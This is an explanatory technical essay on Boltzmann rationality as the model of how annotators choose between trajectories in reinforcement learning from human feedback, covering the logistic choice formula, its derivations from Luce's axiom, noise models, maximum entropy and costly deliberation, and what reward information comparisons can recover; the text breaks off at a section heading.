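# Boltzmann rationality as a model of human choice in reinforcement learning from human feedback

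## How the model says a person compares two trajectories

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each step the system takes, and the system learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write that rule. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. People can often still tell which of two attempts is better, and RLHF infers a reward function from their choices. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) lists ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama 2 and Claude among the systems tuned with RLHF or a variant of it.

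Inferring what people want from their choices requires a theory of how wants produce choices. The usual theory in this field is Boltzmann rationality, in which a person tends to pick the better option and makes fewer mistakes the more the options differ in value.

### From comparisons to a policy

People compare trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions, such as a few seconds of a robot's movement. A trajectory's return is the sum of the rewards along the way. Theorists often discount that sum by multiplying a reward that arrives t steps later by γ^t, with γ between 0 and 1, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) do in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*.

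Learning from preferences goes back at least to 2011, but most later work descends from a three-part system that Christiano and colleagues built at OpenAI and DeepMind.

1. People compare pairs of trajectories. Contractors watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and answered that they preferred one, that the two were equally good, or that they could not compare them. An average answer took three to five seconds.
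2. A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict those answers by assigning a reward to each step of each clip.
3. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy, the rule by which the system selects its actions, to collect as much of the predicted reward as possible.

The three parts ran side by side, so people kept judging new clips of the policy's latest behaviour. With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning from the true reward on a set of simulated robotics tasks. A simulated Hopper robot learned to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward function, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour.

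Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare clips rather than score them because they found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. They also ran a test in which a program, instead of a person, reported either the true total reward of each clip or which clip of a pair was better. On the robotics tasks, the reward model learned much better from comparisons, probably because the size of the rewards varied widely. On Atari games, neither kind of data was consistently better.

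### Why the fitting step needs a model of choice

The second step needs a way to connect the reward model's numerical outputs to the data, which record only which trajectory the person chose.

People answer inconsistently, which quickly breaks the simplest model, that they always choose the trajectory with the higher return. Under that model, each answer constrains the reward function to give the chosen trajectory at least as high a return as the other. If two contractors disagree about the same pair, or one contractor gives different answers on different days, the only reward functions that satisfy both constraints give the two trajectories equal returns. Enough of these contradictions would remove every difference in return worth learning.

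A probabilistic rule allows for contradictory answers by giving the probability of each possible answer under any candidate reward function. The developer can then look for the reward function that makes the actual answers most probable. The result depends on the rule, however, so a wrong rule can lead to wrong rewards.

### The formula

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, state the rule for any number of options. Let C be the set of options and G(c) the return of option c. The probability of choosing c is

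$$P(c \mid C) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, G(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, G(c'))}$$

In words: multiply each option's return by a constant β, take the exponential, and divide by the total over all options. Jeon and colleagues use the formula very broadly. Somebody who demonstrates a task to a robot chooses, on their account, from all the trajectories that were possible, and somebody who hits the off switch chooses between switching off and doing nothing. RLHF mostly needs the plainest case, in which the set holds two trajectories and the person has seen both. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(β G(A)) then leaves

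$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\beta\,(G(A) - G(B)))}$$

which is the logistic function of β times the difference in return. Statisticians know this two-option case as the Bradley–Terry model. Only the difference matters: add ten to both returns and the probability stays where it was. For that reason Christiano and colleagues could shift their learned rewards to an average of zero without losing anything. Other S-shaped curves would also make errors rarer as the gap grows, and the case for this particular one depends on which derivation of it one accepts.

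The constant β, or inverse temperature, sets how strongly a person's choice depends on the difference in return between the two options. At β = 0 the returns have no effect, and the person is equally likely to choose either option. At β = 1 a difference of one unit of return gives odds of about 2.7 to 1 in favour of the better option. As β grows very large, the probability of choosing the better option approaches 1 however small the difference, and the formula reduces to the rigid constraints described above. Jeon and colleagues call β a measure of how rational the person is, which is a slightly loaded name because β only sets the steepness of a curve in the formula.

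Many papers leave β out, which amounts to setting it to 1. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) point this out in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, with Christiano and colleagues among their examples. When there is only one kind of feedback, setting β to 1 is partly just a choice of unit for return, because doubling every return and halving β leaves every choice probability unchanged. It becomes a claim about people once something else fixes the unit, or once a developer combines comparisons with another kind of feedback, such as demonstrations, which may be much harder to give well.

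### A worked example

Take three trajectories with returns A = 3, B = 2 and C = 0. The formula gives these probabilities of choosing the better one:

| Comparison | Difference in return | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.500 | 0.731 | 0.993 |
| B over C | 2 | 0.500 | 0.881 | above 0.999 |
| A over C | 3 | 0.500 | 0.953 | above 0.999 |

At β = 1, about 27 answers in 100 to the question "A or B?" are wrong, and about 5 in 100 to "A or C?". The gap between A and C is three times the gap between A and B, but the probability of choosing A rises only from about 0.73 to 0.95, because the curve flattens towards 1. The odds are about 2.72 to 1 for A over B and 7.39 to 1 for B over C, and multiplying them gives the odds for A over C, about 20.1 to 1. The natural logarithms of the odds therefore add, as 1 + 2 = 3.

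The third row therefore follows from the other two, so people's choices could contradict the model. Suppose a very large sample of people chose A over B 73.1% of the time and B over C 88.1% of the time, but A over C only 90% of the time. The majorities would still rank A above B and B above C, but the log-odds for A over C would be about 2.2 instead of the 3 the formula requires. No set of returns with a single β could reproduce all three figures. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states this additivity as the condition for Boltzmann rationality and applies the model to trained agents instead of people. It fits a score to each object from some of an agent's choices, then checks how often the scores predict which object the agent picks more often in pairs held back from the fit.

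With the same numbers, a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 who is offered A, B and C together picks them with probabilities 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. Adding C does not change the odds of A against B, which are still 2.72 to 1.

### How the formula enters the loss

Nobody hands the returns to the developer, who has to find them by adjusting the reward model until its predictions fit the answers. Christiano and colleagues did this with a cross-entropy loss, a standard measure of how badly a set of predicted probabilities fits what happened. For each pair of clips they recorded the answer as two weights, μ(1) and μ(2): 1 and 0 for a clear preference, one half each for a tie. They dropped pairs that people could not compare. The loss is

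$$-\sum \big[\mu(1)\log \hat{P}(\text{clip 1} \succ \text{clip 2}) + \mu(2)\log \hat{P}(\text{clip 2} \succ \text{clip 1})\big]$$

where P̂ is the logistic formula with β = 1 and with the reward model's own estimates in place of the true returns. This is the only place where the theory of human choice touches the training code.

Suppose the reward model currently gives A a return of 3 and B a return of 2. An answer of "A" adds −ln 0.731, or 0.31, to the loss, and an answer of "B" adds 1.31. If 731 of 1,000 people choose A, the average loss reaches its minimum, 0.582, when the gap between the returns is 1. Equal returns would give an average loss of 0.693. A gap of 3 would give 0.855, which is higher still, because the 269 answers for B would each add much more to the loss. These answers, which the model counts as errors, keep the estimated gap from growing. If all 1,000 people had chosen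 A, the loss would keep falling as the gap widened. The error rate would therefore let a learner infer differences in value from how often people choose each option.

Christiano and colleagues compared the scheme to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other. They also summed the rewards over a clip without discounting, which treats the viewer as indifferent to when in the clip something good happens.

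"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", the paper that brought the Bradley–Terry model into deep reinforcement learning, also added a correction to it. The paper's algorithm assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, on the grounds that people make some errors at a constant rate, however lopsided the pair. In the worked example, this lowers the probability of A over C from 0.953 to 0.907. With the correction, the probability can't exceed 0.95 however large the gap in reward, while the pure formula lets it approach 1.

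### What changes for a language model

For a chatbot, the trajectory is usually just a prompt and a response. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard version, in which an annotator sees a prompt, which may include the earlier conversation, and picks the better of two responses. Each trajectory has only one step, so its return equals its reward. The loss is the one above in shorter notation, log(1 + exp(−(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)))), where x is the prompt, y⁺ is the response the annotator preferred and y⁻ is the other. The reward model is often a pretrained language model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that developers replace its final output layer, which predicts text, with one that outputs a single score.

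In policy training, the developer maximises the predicted reward minus a penalty for drifting from a reference policy, usually the model as it stood before this stage. The penalty is called KL regularisation because it uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Halpern and colleagues write β for the setting that controls how far the policy may drift. This could cause confusion, because the setting describes the training run and is unrelated to how reliably annotators choose. They warn that when this β is high, a small error in the learned reward can move a lot of probability from one response to another.

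When an assistant also browses the web or runs commands, the trajectory becomes long again and may include steps the user never sees.

### What else travels under the name

A paper that "assumes Boltzmann rationality" normally assumes several things at once.

- A reward function exists. Each trajectory has a single value for the person, and that value drives the choice. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) writes this down as a formal assumption and notes that preferences which run in a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A) violate it. Most work adds that the value is a sum of rewards for separate steps.
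- The reward function is the same for all evaluators and at all times. Halpern and colleagues describe the result: annotators become interchangeable, and their disagreements count as noise around one common truth. Lang and colleagues assume a single evaluator with fixed values and no changing moods. They defend this for cases where a written policy or constitution guides the choices.
- The evaluator sees and understands the whole trajectory. This is more demanding than it looks. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, observe that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational chooser would have to estimate the values perfectly, and they conclude that the model does not capture bounded rationality, the limits on what people can work out.
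- Errors depend only on the difference in return. The formula does make close calls harder, a merit that *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) singles out. But two one-line answers and two ten-page reports get the same error rate if the gap in value is the same, and a confident tone cannot sway anyone unless they actually value confidence.
- Errors are independent. Developers multiply the probabilities of all the labels together, as if each mistake were a fresh roll of the dice. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that shared working conditions could push many distressed annotators in the same direction, so that their errors survive averaging; its parameter values are illustrative, and the size of the effect remains to be measured.
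- β is constant. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, object that a fixed β treats all annotators and all comparisons as equally reliable, and every deviation as random where some are systematic.

The choice rule itself needs a value for each option, and it makes the odds of choosing one option over another depend only on the difference in value. It also needs β to stay constant over some range of comparisons. If β could change freely from pair to pair, the rule would predict little beyond which option is chosen more often. Researchers usually also assume that values are sums over steps, that everyone shares the same values, that evaluators see everything, that errors are independent, and that one β covers every person and task. They can drop these assumptions and keep the rule. For example, when an evaluator sees only part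 of what happened, Lang and colleagues replace the return with the return the evaluator expects given what was visible, and keep the logistic curve.

Lang and colleagues call Boltzmann rationality false in practice but "optimistic", meaning that they expect real evaluators to cause problems at least as bad as the ones they derive. The assumption favors the learner because the rate of the evaluator's mistakes reveals how far apart two trajectories are in value. A method that fails under these conditions must therefore be failing for some reason other than those mistakes.

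## Where the formula comes from and what each derivation requires

Researchers have derived the logistic curve from a rule about consistency between menus of options, a theory of noisy judgement, a principle of statistical inference, and a theory that treats thinking as effortful. Some of the assumptions behind these derivations fit a comparison of two trajectories much better than others.

### Luce's choice axiom

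In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a constraint on how often people choose things. Let M be a menu of options and M′ a smaller menu inside it. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection*, state the constraint as

$$P(a \mid M) = P(a \mid M') \sum_{b \in M'} P(b \mid M)$$

The probability of picking a from the large menu equals the probability of picking any item in the small menu from the large one, times the probability of picking a when only the small menu is offered. For example, suppose β = 1 and the earlier trajectories have returns A = 3, B = 2 and C = 0. A person offered all three picks A or B with probability 0.965. Offered only A and B, the person picks A with probability 0.731. The product is 0.705, which is the probability of picking A from all three.

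The Boltzmann formula follows in two steps. Let S be the set of all options, and let v(a) be the probability of picking a from S. With S as the large menu, the axiom becomes v(a) = P(a | M) Σ v(b), where the sum runs over the options in M. Rearranging gives

$$P(a \mid M) = \frac{v(a)}{\sum_{b \in M} v(b)}$$

If every option has some chance of being picked, each v(a) is positive, so we can write it as exp(β G(a)), which gives the formula from the previous section. The odds of picking a over b are v(a)/v(b) on every menu that contains both, a property economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

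Luce's axiom guarantees that some scale v fits the choice frequencies, but it doesn't justify the second step, which treats the logarithm of v as the person's return. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, interpret v itself as a measure of desirability, so odds of 3 to 1 would make one option three times as desirable as the other. RLHF takes the logarithm instead, so the same odds mean a difference of about 1.1 units at β = 1. Both interpretations rank the options identically, but inferring distances between trajectories requires a reason beyond the axiom to prefer one of them.

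### Red buses and blue buses

The economist Gérard Debreu objected in 1960 that the axiom fails when two options are nearly the same. In the usual version of his example, a commuter is equally likely to travel by car or by red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus, identical except for its colour, which doesn't matter to the commuter. All three options have the same v in Luce's formula, so each gets a probability of 1/3, and the buses' combined share rises from 1/2 to 2/3. With ten colours of bus, the car's share would fall to 1/11. EPFL's lecture slides *Nested logit models* work out the intuitive answer, which is 1/2 for the car and 1/4 for each of the two buses. But this changes the odds of car against red bus from 1:1 to 2:1 because of an option that the axiom treats as irrelevant.

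Gul and colleagues consider a choice between a train and three buses of different colours. A traveller offered the train and any one bus picks the bus 60% of the time. If the traveller ignores colour, the train should keep its 40% when all three buses are available, leaving 20% for each bus. The train would then be chosen less often than a bus when the two are paired, but twice as often as each bus when all four options are available. Luce's formula can't reproduce this pattern and instead gives the train 18% of the choices among all four.

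One repair, used in the EPFL slides, is a nested model in which the commuter first chooses between bus and car and then between bus colours. Another, from Gul and colleagues, has the person choose an attribute, such as "bus", and then an option that has it. Both require someone to work out which options count as similar, and Gul and colleagues argue that this depends on the chooser, since some people may care about colour.

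### What remains of the axiom with only two options

Most RLHF comparisons show two trajectories, and there the objection has nothing to work on. It needs a menu that grows from two options to three. Inside the menu {A, B}, the only smaller menus are {A} and {B}, and a person offered only A picks it with certainty. Luce's constraint then reduces to P(A) = 1 × P(A), which is true of any behaviour whatever. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm accordingly call the axiom "vacuous for binary choice". A chatbot's two paraphrases of one answer can't split a vote if the annotator never sees them together with a third response. (Theorists have still traced some failures of RLHF to the axiom.)

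Pairs do have to satisfy a different condition, which Alós-Ferrer and Mihm call the Luce Product Rule:

$$P(A \succ B)\,P(B \succ C)\,P(C \succ A) = P(B \succ A)\,P(C \succ B)\,P(A \succ C)$$

The left side is the probability that three separate answers form a cycle in one direction, and the right side is the probability that they form the reverse cycle. Dividing and taking logarithms gives the additivity of log-odds from the worked example. The hypothetical sample that broke additivity there also breaks this rule, since its two products are 0.064 and 0.029.

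A dataset can break the rule only if it contains closed loops of comparisons. If annotators see exactly two responses to each prompt and never compare responses across prompts, there are no loops. Whatever the choice frequencies are, some assignment of values to responses will then fit them, so a good fit is not evidence for the formula. A neural network reward model could still fit badly, but only because it has to give related values to related responses.

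### Value plus noise

Thirty years before Luce, the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed that each option produces an impression in the person's mind, equal to its true value plus a random disturbance, and that the person picks the option with the stronger impression. He assumed the disturbances were normally distributed. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, gives the resulting probability of choosing A over B as Φ((G(A) − G(B))/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve and σ sets the amount of noise. Statisticians call this the probit model.

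To get the logistic curve, replace the normal distribution with the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell with a long right tail. (McFadden calls it the Weibull distribution, and others call it the double exponential.) The probability that a Gumbel disturbance falls below x is exp(−e^(−x)). Let d be the difference in value between A and B. For A to win, B's disturbance must fall below A's disturbance plus d. Averaging over all values x of A's disturbance gives

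$$P(A \succ B) = \int e^{-x} \exp\!\big(-e^{-x}(1 + e^{-d})\big)\,dx = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}$$

Dividing the disturbances by β puts β back in front of d. The same calculation with more options produces the full Boltzmann formula, so independent Gumbel noise implies Luce's axiom and leads to the same red-bus problem.

The choice between logistic and normal noise matters mainly when one option is much better than the other. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, reports that Luce himself published a table showing almost identical predictions for pairs from the two models. If both curves give the better option a probability of 0.731 at a difference of one unit, the logistic curve gives 0.881 at two units and the normal curve 0.891, which would be hard to tell apart in practice. At six units, the logistic curve predicts about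 25 errors in 10,000 answers and the normal curve about one. The choice of curve also affects the difference inferred from people's answers. If one answer in 1,000 goes to the worse option, the logistic curve implies a gap of 6.9 units and the normal curve a gap of 5.0.

Yellott also proved that comparisons of pairs can't establish that the noise is Gumbel. Other, rather unnatural distributions give exactly the same probabilities for pairs, and the Gumbel becomes the unique source of Luce's model only with choices among three options. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, find no clear economic or psychological justification for assuming that people's impressions have this distribution. Yellott offers a partial one. Someone choosing among a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk should be just as likely to end up with coffee if the table holds five identical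 servings of each. Among models of Thurstone's type, only the one with Gumbel noise guarantees this. The requirement is reasonable, but it too concerns large menus, and it gives no reason to expect that people's impressions actually contain Gumbel noise.

When people compare trajectories, the more worrying assumption is that the disturbances are independent and equally large for every option. Suppose response A* is response A with one typo corrected, and B takes a completely different approach. Among people who look carefully, 99% prefer A* to A, but opinion is evenly split between A and B. The formula adds the log-odds of these two comparisons, 4.6 and 0, and so predicts that 99% will prefer A* to B. The share should actually stay close to half, because hardly anyone who preferred B's approach would change their mind over a typo.

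McFadden describes a model that accounts for this. If people vary in how much they care about each attribute, the noise in a comparison grows with how much the two options' attributes differ. A and A* share nearly everything, so their noise mostly cancels and a small difference in value determines the choice. In RLHF, β would have to be higher for similar pairs than for dissimilar ones. Similarity therefore matters even when people only ever compare two options at a time.

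McFadden also points out that Thurstone's mechanism can describe a population instead of a single person. People with fixed but different values, who each always pick their favourite, produce the same choice frequencies as one person whose values fluctuate at random. The 27% who choose B over A in the worked example may be making a mistake, or they may like B more. Pooled data with one answer from each annotator can't distinguish these cases, although it makes sense to speak of errors only in the first.

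### Maximum entropy

Jeon and colleagues derive the formula from what an observer knows about the person. Suppose the observer knows only that the person's choices earn, on average, ε less than the best available return. Many probability distributions have that average. The principle of maximum entropy recommends the most spread-out of them, on the grounds that any other choice would build in information the observer doesn't have. Formally, the observer maximises the entropy −Σ p(c) ln p(c), subject to the constraint on average return and to the probabilities summing to one. With multipliers β and μ for the two constraints, setting the derivative to zero gives

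$$-\ln p(c) - 1 + \beta\, G(c) + \mu = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p(c) \propto \exp(\beta\, G(c))$$

Here β is the value that makes the average shortfall equal ε, so a larger ε means a smaller β. For the menu of A, B and C, a shortfall of 0.365 corresponds to β = 1, and a shortfall of 1.333, the result of picking at random, corresponds to β = 0.

Jeon and colleagues identify this person with the "satisficer" of Herbert Simon, who argued in the 1950s that people settle for an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. Their conclusion that satisficing and Boltzmann rationality are equivalent seems too strong, because it holds only after the derivation replaces Simon's threshold for each choice with a target for the average. A person who accepts anything above a threshold has no reason to favour the better of two acceptable responses, whereas a Boltzmann-rational person is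 more likely to choose a response the better it is.

The entropy argument also has a difficulty with pairs, because the average return already determines both probabilities. The chance of picking the worse option has to be ε/d, where d is the difference in return, which leaves nothing for the entropy principle to determine. If ε were the same for every pair, the error rate would fall as 1/d instead of following a logistic curve, and it would exceed 1 for very close pairs. For β to be constant, ε has to take a particular value for each pair, such as 0.269 for A against B and 0.142 for A against C. Applying the target to a whole batch of comparisons avoids this problem, since a single constraint on the overall average brings a single multiplier β. The observer then has to assume that annotators trade off errors across the batch, or at least that nothing more specific is known about where the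 errors fall.

### Costly deliberation

A person might choose imperfectly because thinking takes effort. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, describe a decision as a shift from prior probabilities p₀, which the person would follow without thinking, to final probabilities p. They assume that the cost of narrowing down possibilities depends only on their probabilities, that costs add up over successive steps, and that reaching a less probable event costs more. The cost must then be proportional to the negative logarithm of probability. A person who weighs value against this cost maximises

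$$\sum_c p(c)\,G(c) - \frac{1}{\beta} \sum_c p(c) \ln \frac{p(c)}{p_0(c)}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad p(c) \propto p_0(c) \exp(\beta\, G(c))$$

For A against B with even prior odds and β = 1, choosing A with certainty would gain an average of 0.5 units over a coin flip but incur a penalty of ln 2, or 0.693. Choosing A 73.1% of the time gains 0.231 with a penalty of 0.111, and no other probability gives a higher gain minus penalty. The expression has the same form as the objective in the last stage of RLHF, with the reference policy in place of p₀ and the weight on the KL penalty in place of 1/β.

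Boltzmann rationality in its usual form is the special case in which p₀ treats all options equally. If an annotator's p₀ instead favours the response on the left by 2 to 1, then with a gap of one unit and β = 1, they choose the better response 84% of the time when it is on the left and 58% when it is on the right. Developers can randomise the order so that this bias doesn't consistently favour one response, but that doesn't remove a bias towards long responses, because a response has the same length in either position.

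Matějka and McKay derive a similar formula from rational inattention, the theory that people choose how much to find out before they decide. Their decision maker starts with beliefs about what each option is worth, gathers information, giving up λ in payoff for each unit, and then picks the option with the highest expected payoff. Matějka and McKay measure information by the expected fall in Shannon entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. The optimal strategy gives option i a probability proportional to exp((vᵢ + αᵢ)/λ), where vᵢ is the payoff and αᵢ is a weight that reflects prior beliefs, so 1/λ corresponds to β. The weights drop out when the options are exchangeable in advance, meaning that the person has no reason to expect one to be better than another. When the weights stay, the model can violate Luce's axiom, and it handles the bus example correctly because a person who knows beforehand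 that two options have the same payoff treats them as one option.

Rational inattention fits paid annotators less well. The theory assumes that the person choosing receives the payoff, but an annotator who will never use either response may gain little from finding the better one. A unit of information would also have to take the same effort to acquire for a limerick as for a legal brief. The logistic shape depends on measuring information with Shannon entropy. Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2017) establish a general equivalence between rational inattention and discrete choice models, so a different measure can lead to a different choice curve.

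### A description or a default

The theory of costly deliberation leads to a regress if taken literally. Ortega and Braun note that a person who consciously balanced value against effort would face a harder problem than finding the best option. They propose that the person instead searches at random until time runs out, and that the formula is an observer's summary of the result, with β acting as the number of options sampled. This explanation works poorly for pairs, because a person who draws m times from two equally likely options and keeps the best one seen picks the worse option with probability 1/2^m, however close the two options are in value.

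The drift-diffusion model from psychology, which Alós-Ferrer and Mihm list among the models that generate logit probabilities, is probably the most plausible account of an actual decision process. It assumes that noisy evidence accumulates for one option or the other until the balance reaches a threshold and the person answers. Hurried annotators with a low threshold would have a low β. For one β to apply to a whole dataset, the threshold and the noise would have to stay fixed, and the evidence would have to arrive at a rate proportional to the difference in value. People who repeat a comparison under different conditions may well meet neither requirement.

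The four derivations overlap too heavily to count as four separate pieces of evidence. Independent Gumbel noise and Luce's axiom give the same probabilities on every menu, and Ortega and Braun observe that their trade-off is the maximum-entropy problem with the objective and the constraint exchanged. None of the derivations starts from observations of people comparing trajectories. In 1927, Thurstone chose the normal distribution only tentatively and suggested trying others, including triangular ones, to see which fitted best. The logistic curve became the default because it is convenient. It needs one parameter and, as McFadden stresses, is easy to compute for large menus. Whether it also describes annotators has to be tested, and the most informative tests would use closed loops of comparisons, pairs that vary widely in how similar the two options are, and pairs so lopsided that errors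 should almost never happen.

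## What a learner can recover from such choices

If a person chooses by the logistic formula and will answer as many questions as the learner asks, the learner can infer the returns from the choices.

### Running the formula backwards

The learner asks about the same pair, A or B, over and over, until the share of answers for A settles at the true choice probability p. On the logistic curve every difference in return has its own probability, so the learner can solve the formula for the difference:

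$$\beta\,(G(A) - G(B)) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The right-hand side is the log-odds. With β = 1, the three trajectories from the earlier example come out like this:

| Comparison | Probability | Odds | Recovered gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.731 | 2.7 to 1 | 1 |
| B over C | 0.881 | 7.4 to 1 | 2 |
| A over C | 0.953 | 20 to 1 | 3 |

This yields only the gaps between the trajectories' values, so the learner has to pick one trajectory and give it a value. If C is worth 0, then B is worth 2 and A is worth 3, but any other starting value would work equally well. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning the strength of preferences, describes the same step of taking any item as a reference and adding each recovered gap to the reference's value.

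Lang and colleagues present a proposition, which they credit to Skalse and colleagues, that the choice probabilities for all pairs of trajectories determine the return function up to an added constant. A constant changes every policy's expected return by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. Unlimited comparisons therefore determine the best policy if the person sees everything that happened.

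### From returns to rewards

Different reward functions can produce the same returns. Skalse and colleagues worked out which reward functions are consistent with various kinds of data, assuming unlimited answers and a known β and discount factor γ.

Suppose first that people compare trajectory fragments of any length, including a fragment with no steps at all, which has a return of 0. If a person prefers a single step (action a, from state s to state s′) to this empty fragment with probability p, then

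$$R(s, a, s') = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Repeating this for every step determines the reward on all possible transitions. The reward on impossible transitions, such as a robot passing through a wall, remains undetermined because nobody can judge a clip of them.

Comparisons of full trajectories, from a starting state onwards, leave more open. They don't constrain the reward on transitions that the system can't reach from any starting state. They also can't detect a change called potential shaping. To shape a reward, give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and replace the reward with

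$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Potential shaping changes the reward at each step by adding the discounted potential of the state entered and subtracting the potential of the state left. Over a full trajectory, these terms cancel except for the potential of the starting state, which is subtracted from the return. Skalse and colleagues call the shaping k-initial when every starting state has the same potential k. Every return then falls by k, so the choice probabilities stay the same.

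For example, a robot gets a reward of 0 for lifting a cup, 2 for placing it on a shelf and 0 for dropping it, with γ = 0.9. If the state "holding the cup" has a potential of 1 and every other state has a potential of 0, the shaped rewards are 0.9 for lifting, 1 for placing and −1 for dropping. An episode that ends with the cup on the shelf still has a return of 1.8, and one that ends with a drop still has a return of 0. Comparisons between whole episodes therefore can't show whether the person values the lifting or only the placing, however many comparisons there are.

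The remaining ambiguity in the learned reward rarely matters for choosing a policy. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal. Ambiguity about the rewards for unreachable transitions is also harmless, as long as the system stays in the environment it learned in. If those transitions later become reachable, for example because someone opens a door to a new room, the learned rewards for them are guesses.

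In most RLHF experiments the two clips have the same length, so adding a constant to the reward at every step raises both returns equally and the comparison can't reveal it. The constant can still change the best policy. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022), which favours a different model based on regret, gives the example of a grid world where the reward is −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal. Changing the reward to +1 per step doesn't affect people's choices between equally long clips, but the best policy is now to avoid the goal forever. In the paper's own grid-world experiments, the usual model performed catastrophically until the researchers added a stopgap for this problem. The problem doesn't arise when episodes have a fixed length, or in single-step tasks such as choosing one chatbot response.

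### Why errors are informative

A person with the same values who never makes a mistake chooses A over B and B over C every time. Returns of 3, 2 and 0 fit these answers, but so do 3, 1 and 0, or 1,000, 1 and 0, so the learner can recover only the ranking. Noisy answers can be more informative than perfect ones because a Boltzmann-rational person's mistakes would also reveal the gaps between returns.

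Skalse and colleagues prove that the environment affects how precisely an error-free ranking of fragments determines the rewards. Multiplying every reward by a positive constant never changes the ranking. In the worst case, neither does any other change that preserves the rewards' order and keeps zero at zero.

A ranking can reveal the relative sizes of rewards, but only where the environment offers combinations that balance each other or nearly do. In an environment with one state and two actions, with rewards of 1 and 1 + γ, taking the better action once is worth as much as taking the other twice in a row. A person's indifference between those two fragments fixes the ratio of the rewards, even if the person never makes an error. In another environment, the system takes one step with a positive reward and then stays forever in a state that earns nothing, so any positive reward for that step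 gives the same ranking. For full trajectories, Skalse and colleagues give only a partial answer. The ranking leaves at least k-initial shaping, rescaling and the rewards of unreachable transitions undetermined, and in some environments more.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found something similar for demonstrations, where the learner watches a person act. They simulated people in random decision problems with 10 states, two actions and 64 candidate reward settings. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 10 gave the learner more information than a perfectly rational one, and so did people with most of the other biases tested, at some strength. They also proved that Boltzmann behaviour can be "arbitrarily more informative" than perfect rationality, because many rewards can share the same optimal behaviour but produce different errors. In all these results, the learner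 knows exactly which kind of errors the person makes.

The advantage shrinks when β is very low or very high. At β = 0, the person's answers are coin flips, and the learner can recover nothing from them. At β = 5, the person picks C over B about once in 22,000 answers, so a learner with a few thousand answers would probably see no errors and learn only the order of the person's preferences.

### A sure thing against a gamble

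A learner needs to know how far apart the rewards of different outcomes are when it has to act under uncertainty. If one action is certain to produce B, while another produces A or C with equal probability, the first has the higher expected reward only if B's reward exceeds the average of A's and C's.

| | Returns 3, 2, 0 | Returns 3, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a sure B | 2 | 1 |
| Value of the even gamble on A or C | 1.5 | 1.5 |
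| Best action | take B | gamble |
| Choices of A over B (β = 1) | 73.1% | 88.1% |
| Choices of B over C (β = 1) | 88.1% | 73.1% |

An error-free person ranks the trajectories A, B, C in both cases, so the learner can't tell from their answers whether to gamble. It can tell from the error rates of a Boltzmann-rational person. Knox and colleagues use the same structure in a proof. A safe action earns 0, and a risky one has equal chances of a win and a loss of 10. The risk is worth taking if the win is worth 11 but not if it is worth 9, although the three outcomes are ranked the same way in both cases.

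The other way to learn the distances between returns is to ask people about gambles. Someone who assigns returns of 3, 2 and 0 to A, B and C is indifferent between a sure B and a gamble that gives A two times out of three and C otherwise, which places B two-thirds of the way from C to A. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern built their theory of utility on choices like this in the 1940s. Skalse and colleagues show that error-free choices between gambles on full trajectories determine the reward up to k-initial shaping, rescaling and unreachable transitions. Boltzmann-rational choices between single trajectories leave the same ambiguity when β is unknown, so in RLHF the noise in people's answers provides the information that a utility theorist would get by asking about gambles.

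The order of people's preferences can also mislead a learner when outcomes are certain, if people judge pieces of a task instead of the whole. In an example adapted from Knox and colleagues, a robot can leave a building by a direct exit with a penalty of 4 or by a longer route of two steps with a penalty of 1 each. The robot should take the longer route in this case, and the direct exit if each step of the longer route has a penalty of 3. But an error-free person who compares single steps prefers a step of the longer route to the direct exit in both cases.

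### What order needs and what distance needs

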